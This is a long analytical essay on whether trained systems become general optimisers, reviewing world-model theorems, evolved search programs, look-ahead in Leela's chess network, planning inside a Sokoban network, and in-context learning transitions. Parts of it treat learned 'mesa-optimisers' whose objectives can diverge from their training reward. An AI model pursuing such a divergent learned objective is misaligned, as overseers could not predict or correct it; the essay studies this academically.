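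*Searching for Search* also gives some reasons to doubt that language models search internally. They are transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps. No layer can pass information back to itself, so a network that needs the same subroutine five times in one pass has to learn it in five places. Such a network might instead be using "a giant bag of heuristics". These limits are less restrictive for a model that writes out its reasoning, because each new word starts another pass. Researchers have also found some networks that look ahead within a single pass.

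The amount of searching a system does is a poor guide to its generality. Deep Blue searched enormously many positions but could play only chess. A language model can answer questions on thousands of subjects with one pass through its network per word, whatever mixture of methods it uses. If generality depends on how a system works inside, it must therefore depend on how widely the system can apply its methods, not on how much it searches.

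### One algorithm or many?

A system could handle many kinds of problem because it has one method that suits them all, or because it has a large collection of methods. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an exploratory forum essay, calls these the compact and ensemble hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that some single algorithms, not made up of narrower ones, optimise efficiently across real-world domains. The ensemble hypothesis is that no single algorithm works across these domains, or that any that do are hopelessly slow, and that a general system is many narrow optimisers joined together, with something to choose between them and combine their results.

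A short program isn't necessarily compact in this sense. Levin's universal search takes only a few lines to describe, but it works by running every narrow program until one succeeds.

If general intelligence is compact, a system that gets better at prediction in one field should get better in most others, and one good idea could improve everything at once. If it is an ensemble, the system has to learn each field more or less separately, and progress should be much slower. According to the essay, the two hypotheses may be the ends of a spectrum, though real systems will probably cluster near one end or the other.

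Its main evidence for the ensemble hypothesis comes from human vision. Damage to one region of the brain can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and very rarely the reverse happens. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. If people had one general method for recognising images, or even faces, this specialisation would be surprising. Evidence against the hypothesis comes from people born blind, in whom the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading Braille.

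This evidence is weaker than it looks because it mostly concerns the mechanisms that exist after learning. A single general learning procedure could produce a specialised face recogniser in a child who sees thousands of human faces, just as AlphaZero's procedure produces a network that plays only chess. The Braille example suggests that something like this happens in the brain. Recognising faces is also a much older ability than abstract reasoning, so evolution has had longer to specialise it.

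The ensemble hypothesis also allows a system to create narrow optimisers as it needs them, which makes it very similar to the compact hypothesis. The difficult part is creating a suitable optimiser for an unfamiliar problem, and a single general algorithm could do that. The two hypotheses differ clearly only if the set of narrow optimisers is more or less fixed.

Generality would more naturally be all-or-nothing if it came from a compact algorithm, which a system either has or lacks, than if it came from an ensemble, which could grow one piece at a time. But compact algorithms could still vary in speed and range, and an ensemble could improve abruptly when it gained a good way of choosing between its parts.

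### Recovering a model from behaviour

Looking inside a system rarely settles such questions, but a mathematical result links general competence to at least part of what a system contains. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals, one can recover an accurate model of its environment from its choices alone.

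They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P that an action leads from one state to another depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees which state it is in, and doesn't choose actions at random. A world model is an estimate P̂ of every such probability.

A simple goal is to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these simple goals, called subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.2 and the best possible chance of achieving a goal is 50%, the agent's chance must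 be at least 40%.

For example, suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes, and an investigator wants to learn this number from a robot's choices. The investigator gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can first turn left and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can first turn right and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The robot's first move shows which outcome it is betting on.

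| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than k |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most k |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

As the investigator raises k, a perfect robot changes its bet at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse bet if that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. It could change at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. More pushes give a more precise estimate but require a robot that is competent at longer goals, since ten pushes already make a goal of depth 21.

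In general, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for P = 0.5, where it is largest.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.03 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must have a good model of its environment if it keeps that up on very long goals. The model can still be inaccurate about rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand tries, the model of an agent that performs perfectly on goals of depth 51 could be wrong about the event's probability by about 0.006, which is six times the true value.

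The result also doesn't apply to agents that only pursue goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, need not reveal anything about how large any of these probabilities is. To open a door at the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

The researchers tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error of the recovered model fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method still worked well on average. However, the researchers had built each agent to learn an explicit model and plan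 with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from agents designed to learn one, but doesn't show that other agents acquire one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem links general behaviour to internal structure because the information has to be somewhere in the agent. This link is a matter of degree, since the limit on the model's error shrinks steadily as the failure rate falls or the goals get longer, and there is no goal length at which an accurate model suddenly becomes necessary. But the formula only limits how wrong the model can be, so a real agent's model could still improve in a jump.

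The theorem does not answer Block's argument, though. Richens and colleagues note that it proves the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation and goal would pass the test, and the investigator could extract the same probabilities from it. The table's size again rules it out. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) states that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A simple example of such growth is 2^(2^n), which already exceeds 10^300 at n = 10.

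But the proof doesn't need all of those goals. For each probability, a small set of either-or bets is enough, so an agent could be good at those bets, and contain all the information, while being bad at nearly everything else. Cifuentes reduced the requirement further, to bets that compare only two sequences of results at a time, whereas "at most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176. With the 30% door, a perfect robot would rather bet on three failures in a row (34%) than on one opening (30%), but would rather bet on one opening than on four failures in a row (24%). Those two choices show that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

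Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as the failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. The theorem still holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent that moves at random will eventually push the door ten times, even if it can't tell that it has, so it only has to know which bet to take at the start. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the probabilities.

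*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) limits an agent's average failure rate instead of requiring competence at every goal. Suppose an agent must bet on one of two outcomes, with chances of 75% and 25%. Choosing the less likely outcome loses two thirds of the achievable success, so an agent with an average failure rate of 10% on such bets can choose it at most 15% of the time. When the agent sees only part of its environment, Nayebi shows that it must still remember enough to tell apart the situations that the tasks distinguish, but its choices no longer reveal the underlying probabilities without further assumptions. An agent needs only the structure that its tasks test, so the choice of tasks matters here as much as it did for the measures of generality.

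A more serious criticism concerns the demand for one failure rate at every depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that decides from its current state and goal alone can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 1 as goals get longer. Small shortfalls can multiply, and an agent that does 99% as well as possible at each subgoal then does about 37% as well over 100 subgoals and less than 1% as well over 500. The bottom row of the table above may therefore describe almost no real agent.

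Lu and colleagues instead check one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. In their example at depth 100, this reduced the limit on the error from 5.31% to 0.67%. However, the investigator must already know the true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass. In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often went round in circles when it had to write on the paper.

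This makes generality look patchy as well as graded, but patchiness does not by itself support the ensemble hypothesis. The agent in the maze found all its routes with A*, the same retargetable search that can plan a drive to Seattle. Its method was equally general for both tasks, and it failed at one because its map was wrong there.

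## Can a narrow optimiser arise by small steps from something that is not one?

People wrote the A* search that guided the agent through the maze, as well as the searches in Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero. The respondent in the 2023 exchange thought such searches had to be designed, because mutating a program that isn't a chess engine and keeping whatever performs better would never produce a chess engine. If so, any optimiser that arises without a designer should be general. Stockfish's gradual move to a learned evaluation function doesn't test this claim, because Stockfish was a chess engine throughout.

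The respondent's conclusion also needs the premise that small steps can lead to a general optimiser even though they can't lead to a narrow one. Human evolution suggests that they can lead to a general one. A defender could explain the difference by saying that a little planning ability helps an animal find food, avoid predators and win mates, so every improvement is useful, whereas a partly built chess engine wins no games. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the view that generality is all-or-nothing, because it relies on a series of ancestors who could each plan for slightly more kinds of situation than the one before.

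To show that a narrow optimiser can arise by small steps from something that is not one, a system would have to search over options and score them, do so in only a few kinds of task, and use a search that nobody wrote. The candidates come from simulated evolution, biology and trained networks.

### Landscapes and steps

Biologists often picture evolution as a walk across a fitness landscape, an image Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each possible design is a point on the landscape, and its height shows how well the design performs. Two designs are neighbours if a single change turns one into the other. A process that keeps only improvements can climb the hill it starts on, but it can't cross a valley, and it has no direction to follow on a flat plain, where all neighbours perform equally well. In this picture, the respondent's islands are peaks surrounded by useless designs.

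Whether a peak is isolated depends on what counts as a single change. Deleting one bracket from Stockfish's source code usually gives a program that doesn't run, which means that many of the programs one edit away from a working engine are worthless. Genetic mutations tend to do less damage. Many have no effect, and others make a leg slightly longer or a nerve cell slightly more active. A cell can also copy a gene by accident, and the spare copy can then change while the original keeps working.

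Network weights are more forgiving still. A weight is just a number, and changing it by a thousandth usually changes the network's output very little. Training also doesn't have to guess which changes will help. It calculates how the error L would respond to a small change in each weight w, and then moves all the weights at once:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. A network with a million weights can move in a million independent directions, and it is stuck only if no combination of them reduces the error.

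For trained networks, the question comes down to whether the finished network searches. Training usually begins with random weights, which do nothing useful, and changes them in many tiny steps. If the finished network searches, then small steps can lead from something that doesn't search to something that does.

Learning can also change the shape of a fitness landscape. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated organisms with 20 switches, where only one of the 2^20 possible settings (about a million) was any use. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct switches does no better than one with none, so the landscape is flat except for a single spike, much like the needle functions that make search hard in Everitt and colleagues' results.

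Hinton and Nowlan then let each gene either fix its switch or leave it open. During its life, an organism could try up to 1,000 random settings of its open switches, and it stopped if it hit the right combination. If it had n tries left at that point, its expected number of offspring was proportional to

1 + 19n / 1000

The table shows what this formula implies for organisms whose fixed switches are all correct.

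| Switches left open | Chance of success in 1,000 tries | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 20 |

Learning gives organisms with nearly the right genes an advantage, so evolution can improve them in small steps. In the first generation, each gene had a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of leaving its switch open to learning. About 3 organisms in 1,000 therefore had no wrong genes, and some of these had a fair chance of learning the right settings for their open switches. Wrong genes almost disappeared within a few dozen generations, although no organism passed on what it had learned. Many switches stayed open because fixing the last few genetically gave very little further advantage.

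These organisms do search, since they try settings until one works, and they are extremely narrow. But Hinton and Nowlan wrote the guessing into the simulation, so although their result shows what evolution can reach with the help of search, it doesn't show that evolution can produce search.

### Evolving search and learning

In *Evolution of an Efficient Search Algorithm for the Mate-In-N Problem in Chess* (2007), Ami Hauptman and Moshe Sipper used genetic programming to evolve a search algorithm for finding a move that forces checkmate within a set number of moves. Genetic programming keeps a population of small programs, mutates them, swaps pieces between them, and breeds from the best. On the hardest problems, the evolved programs examined 47% fewer positions than Crafty, a strong chess engine written by people.

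The evolved programs are optimisers in the structural sense, because they search possible lines of play for one that ends in mate, and they are even narrower than Deep Blue. But people supplied the rules of chess and a set of building blocks, which they chose because they wanted a chess search and knew roughly what one needs. The experiment is evidence that blind variation can improve a chess search, but it didn't start far enough from chess to refute the respondent's denial.

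Esteban Real and his co-authors gave evolution much less help in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). They evolved machine-learning programs from basic mathematical operations. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answer, and all three started empty. Evolution changed the programs at random and periodically selected those that did best on a set of tasks.

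In the first experiments, randomly weighted "teacher" networks supplied the right answers. Starting from empty programs, evolution produced neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the method of small downhill steps described above. Real and his co-authors then had the programs tell apart two kinds of photograph, and allowed a larger choice of operations. In other runs they started from an existing learning algorithm, and evolution adapted it to the task. When the task required it, the programs acquired something like dropout, which ignores random parts of a network during training to prevent the network from fitting its examples too closely. When the program had to learn quickly, it acquired a step size that shrinks over time.

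An empty program is about as far from an optimiser as a program can be, so these results are hard to reconcile with the picture of islands. Gradient descent is also Hubinger and colleagues' standard example of a base optimiser, although it steps towards lower error rather than comparing finished alternatives. People still supplied the loop that showed each program its examples and the right answers.

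However, these evolved programs aren't very narrow. They only handle tasks that match a list of numbers with an answer, but a great many tasks fit that description. Each program is a learning procedure, and it is broader than any model it trains, just as AlphaZero's learning procedure is broader than any of the players it trains. *AutoML-Zero* is therefore good evidence that optimisers can arise from nothing by small steps, but weaker evidence that narrow ones can.

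### A spider that takes detours

*Portia*, a group of small jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, evolved without a designer. In experiments by Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson in the 1990s, a spider on a raised platform could see its prey and two winding routes, only one of which led to the prey. To reach either route, the spider had to climb down to where it could no longer see the prey. The spiders took the correct route more often than the wrong one, even when the correct route first led away from the prey.

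Nobody knows whether the spider compares the two routes. Its behaviour suggests planning, since a spider that simply walked towards its prey would often fail. But it might trace an unbroken line back from the prey with its eyes, then head for wherever the line ends. That would be a good rule for finding routes, with little or no weighing of alternatives. *Portia* also plucks the webs of other spiders, varying its signals until one lures the owner closer. That makes it unusually versatile for a spider, but nearly all of this skill goes into hunting.

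When asked about animals, the respondent said that many are not learned optimisers, and that those that are would be nowhere near as powerful as humans. If *Portia* does compare routes, the claim is in some difficulty, because either a spider is a general intelligence, which sounds wrong, or evolution has produced a narrow optimiser. The respondent could still say that *Portia* only follows a clever rule, and behaviour alone is unlikely to show whether it does.

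### Look-ahead in a chess network

Trained networks are much easier to examine than spiders, because researchers can read and change every number inside them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, the engine modelled on AlphaZero, without the engine's tree search. The network picks a move in a single pass, and on its own it still reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

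They wanted positions in which looking ahead would matter. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Anyone who doesn't foresee the rook move will think that the knight move just loses a knight.

One way to look for such foresight is to train a probe, a very simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from the network's internal numbers. Jenner and colleagues trained one to predict the square of the third move (h4 in the example) while the network was still choosing the first. It was right 92% of the time. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was right only 15% of the time, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

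A probe can show that the network contains the information but not whether the network uses it, so the researchers also tested whether it does. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's choice of move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its internal numbers for one square, in one layer, with those from the changed position. Because the network keeps separate numbers for each of the 64 squares, this shows which squares hold information that affects the choice of move.

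Replacing the numbers for the third move's square in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The altered square and the first move's square also mattered, as expected. Replacing the numbers for the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into 37%.

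The researchers also found part of the mechanism. An attention head is a component that carries information from one square to another, and one head often carried it from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing this connection, one of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks. If the third move was a knight move, for example, stopping the knight heads from carrying information out of the knight's landing square usually lowered the log odds a lot, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

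A search has to compare alternatives, so looking ahead along one line of play is not yet a search. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares alternatives, but Cruz (2025) did in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He collected 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly divided between two good first moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it compared the two. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though those of the seventh were hard to interpret.

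Cruz says he can't definitively tell whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. One reason to doubt that it plans is that it handles different kinds of puzzle differently. For instance, the head that carries information back from later moves matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and another head matters more when it doesn't. But the first head responds to the same pattern of squares whether it occurs at the first, third or fifth move, which would be unlikely if the network were using a collection of unrelated rules.

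A later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), complicates this. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but lost its place before the end. They found 23,601 solved puzzles using the same selection criteria.

The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The probes and interventions gave much the same results as before, though with smaller effects. In these puzzles, however, the late layers favoured safe moves, while 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal numbers away from this preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten. A separate output of the network forecasts the result of the game, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles this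 forecast was more favourable after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

A program that always played the best line it had found would not behave like this. Look-ahead influences the network's move, but learned habits can outweigh it. I would still call Leela's network an optimiser, though an untidy one.

 A person who sees a winning sacrifice and doesn't dare to play it can still plan.

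The network is narrow, since it can output only chess moves and a forecast of the game's result. Nobody wrote look-ahead into it, but it was trained to match the moves preferred by a tree search that people had written. The training data contained only the results of that search, not its method, so the network had to find its own way of getting similar results. Someone who denies that a narrow optimiser can arise by small steps could still say that the network absorbed an existing search. A network that learned to plan without any search to copy would be a better test.

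### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Researchers usually study a version with a floor of 8 by 8 squares and four boxes.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. The method was "model-free", meaning the researchers did not give the network the rules, a way to predict the results of its moves, or a search procedure. The network does carry a memory from step to step, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. It solved more levels when it had to wait a few steps before starting, as one would expect if it were working something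 out.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans inside a network of this type. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, yet they did far better than similar probes given only the board. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board.

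The arrows also changed while the network was deciding. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a short route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

To test whether the network acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. They then changed the network's internal numbers so that the plan marked the squares on the short route "never" and pointed along the long route at its start. If the plans were only a by-product, this should not have changed the route the network took. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

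| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million of training. Copies with clearer plans generally gained more from extra waiting time, so the two abilities developed together.

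These levels were simple and handmade. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested similar probes on difficult levels, where the probe for boxes predicted over 90% of moves up to 50 steps ahead. Changing the plan for a box changed what happened to it in about half of cases. The network often did not follow changes that would have got a box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when success in any of the three other directions counted.

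The network sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, although it loses points for every step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, so most of them apparently served to give it more time to plan.

All this shows that the network has plans, but a system could have a plan without comparing it with others. Taufeeque and colleagues drew this distinction and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in the sense of producing several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They looked for a number representing each plan's value and did not find one.

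A year later, several of the same researchers changed their minds after working out the network's method from its weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the network stores its plans in 59 grids of numbers, with one number for each square. A high number in a "right" grid means a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these grids had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the network's other 37 grids cut it by 10.5%.

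Roughly, the network builds a route by first marking squares next to the boxes and the targets. Each round of computation then extends these marks by a square or so, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, turning a corner if the way ahead is blocked. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. When a route runs into an obstacle, these numbers spread back along the route and erase it, so another can form. If two routes form for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

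Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, with a planning process and a value function that it learned in training. They found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately. Their case is good, though it depends on how strictly one reads Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The network produces alternatives, raises or lowers their scores, and keeps the better one. It scores parts of a route, but never gives a whole plan a single value. This shouldn't disqualify it, since A*, a standard search algorithm, also scores partial routes.

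The network is narrow, because it can only move up, down, left or right in a Sokoban level. It trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares (including the outer walls), but it solved a 40 by 40 level after people made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. The larger level was still the same task.

Nobody programmed the search, but Guez and colleagues did choose a network that suits one. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and repeating the same layers gives it time to extend a route. This design may have helped the search to form, but people also design the networks in which the respondent feared that general optimisers would form. If choosing a suitable network counts as designing the optimiser, then every optimiser inside a trained network has a designer, and the respondent's prediction doesn't apply to AI.

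### Are these systems too simple to count?

The table compares the candidates on the three conditions that a counterexample has to meet.

| Case | Does it search over options and score them? | Is it narrow? | Where did the search come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Nowlan's organisms | Barely | Yes | People |
| Evolved programs for finding mates | Yes | Yes | Evolution, using parts that people chose |
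| *AutoML-Zero*'s programs | Partly | Not very | Evolution, inside a loop that people wrote |
| *Portia* | Possibly | Fairly | Evolution |
| Leela's network | Partly | Yes | Training on the results of a search that people wrote |
| Sokoban network | Yes, on a fair reading | Yes | Training |

The Sokoban network is the best counterexample. The respondent would probably reply that the network is too simple, like the simulated agents in the 2023 exchange, and optimises only in the way a thermostat does.

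This reply may well be right about some of those agents, but it doesn't work for the Sokoban network. Unlike a thermostat, the network makes better decisions when it has more time, solving more levels when it has to wait, and it has alternatives to discard. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Bush and colleagues note that networks of this type have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban, even though MuZero has a search procedure that people built in.

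The network is small, with about 1.3 million weights, and its method can be described in a paragraph. So can minimax, and the respondent accepted chess engines as optimisers without hesitation, so simplicity can't be a reason to exclude only the network.

The respondent could instead test whether a second optimiser with its own objective would explain the system better. The Sokoban network's objective is nearly the one its trainers wanted, so a second objective would add little to the explanation. The two objectives do differ slightly, though. Training penalised the network for every step, but the numbers in its plans don't reflect a route's length. The network usually prefers a short route only because a short route connects the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes, which someone who knew only the training reward would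 not have predicted.

If that difference is too slight, the test excludes the Sokoban network because its goal is harmless, not because it is narrow. The respondent claimed that learned optimisers are general, and a harmless narrow one would still refute that claim. Researchers also now have at least one small learned optimiser to practise on, and the 2024 team published its network partly for this purpose. Lessons from it may not apply to a broader system with goals of its own.

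These cases do suggest a weaker version of the claim, that narrow training can produce narrow optimisers. The Sokoban network was trained only on Sokoban and Leela's network only on chess, so neither was under pressure to plan for anything else. They don't show what kind of optimiser, if any, would form in a network trained on a very wide range of tasks, such as a large language model. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man, but they say that nobody has yet shown that a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. A broadly trained network might develop one planner for everything, or a separate one for each kind of task, as the ensemble hypothesis predicts.

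## Do trained systems become general gradually or suddenly?

The Sokoban network was trained on a single kind of task, but researchers can also train a network on many tasks and see what changes as the number increases. The most convenient way to do this uses in-context learning, in which a network learns a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, if a user types three invented words with their plurals, a language model will often form the plural of a fourth by the same rule.

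Small networks can also learn a new task from examples, and experimenters can control every task they train on. Suppose a network has trained on 1,000 tasks and is then given examples of a new one. It will do badly if it has only memorised the 1,000 tasks, because it will treat the new task as one of them, but if it has acquired a method for learning such tasks, it should do about as well as it did on the training tasks. Experimenters can train many networks that differ only in their number of training tasks and see whether success on new tasks rises steadily or jumps.

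### From memorising to learning

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made their tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled all the images in the same random way and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might be labelled 7. Knowing the labels in one task therefore didn't help in another. The network was given up to 100 images in a row and had to label each one using the earlier images and their correct labels.

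They varied the number of tasks and the size of the network, and found three kinds of behaviour.

| Tasks in training | Does it improve with examples of a training task? | Does it improve with examples of a new task? |
|---|---|---|
| Few | No, it does well from the start | No |
| More | Yes, the examples show which task it is | No |
| Many | Yes | Yes |

The last kind needed at least 2^13 (8,192) tasks and a large enough network. Some runs used up to 2^25 (about 34 million). A simpler network that saw only one image at a time never generalised to new tasks, and the number of tasks it could memorise grew in proportion to its size.

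The network was trained only on digits. After seeing 99 examples of a new task, it labelled the next image correctly 74% of the time for digits and 62% for pictures of clothing. Guessing would give 10%. Ordinary gradient descent on the same examples reached 70% for digits and 51% for clothing. On small colour photographs, the network was correct only 19% of the time.

The change from memorising to generalising was sudden in that nearly every network ended up clearly doing one or the other. Kirsch and colleagues trained networks from 32 different sets of random starting weights for each number of tasks. With about 6,000 tasks, a network could end up either memorising or generalising, and with many more it always generalised. The change was much smoother when they made the tasks from pictures of clothing.

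Individual networks also improved suddenly during training. In one run the error barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. But Kirsch and colleagues removed this delay by leaving the labels unshuffled in part of each batch of training data. The network first memorised those labels and then moved smoothly to learning new ones. Whether the ability arrived suddenly or gradually therefore depended on the mix of training tasks.

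### Two ways to fit a line

It is easier to tell memorising from learning if one can calculate what a perfect memoriser and a perfect learner would do. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a task that allows this. Each example is a list x of 8 numbers with a target

y = w · x + noise

Each task is defined by w, a hidden list of 8 numbers, and w · x means multiplying each number in w by the matching number in x and adding the results. The network is given up to 16 examples and predicts each target from the earlier examples. Training used a fixed set of M tasks, and the test used new tasks drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution.

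The best predictor for someone who knows that only the M training tasks can occur estimates w as a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

The sum inside the exponential runs over the examples seen so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A training task that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight. If any w can occur, the best predictor is ridge regression:

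ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X is a table of the inputs seen so far, y is the list of their targets and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary line-fitting with the weights pulled slightly towards zero.

Suppose w is a single number, the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and the noise has variance 0.25. A new task has w = 0.4, and every example happens to be x = 1 and y = 0.4. After one example, the memorising estimate is 0.92 and the ridge estimate is 0.32. After ten, they are 1.00 and 0.39. More examples bring the ridge estimate closer to 0.4 but move the memorising estimate towards 1, which is the wrong task.

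With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor. As the number of tasks rose further, its performance shifted smoothly towards that of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found the threshold by keeping the number of tasks fixed and training on more examples of each. The extra examples made the network more like the memorising predictor below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. They infer that the smooth change would become sharp with unlimited examples per task.

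The threshold varied between networks. For a smaller network it was between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and making that network deeper or wider raised it, probably because a larger network can memorise more. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, and each doubling of the length of x roughly doubled it. If the threshold marked the point where a general core appears, a more capable network would probably not need more tasks to reach it.

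Theoretical models of this experiment differ on how sharp the change should be. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) derives a sharp transition in a simplified network with very long inputs. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), the transition occurs when the number of training tasks equals the length of x. That would be only 8 tasks in the experiment above, so the model doesn't predict the measured threshold. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) describes a crossover in which more varied training gradually narrows the gap between old tasks and new ones.

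### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

A sudden improvement in behaviour can also hide slow changes inside a network. The best-known case is modular addition, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 55 + 71 = 13. A small network trained on some of the possible sums soon gets all of them right but does badly on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

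Nanda and his co-authors worked out how such a network adds, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It treats each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles with identities such as

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the network needs no separate rule for wrapping round. It uses several such circles, each with its own frequency (the number of full turns the angle makes as the input runs from 0 to 113).

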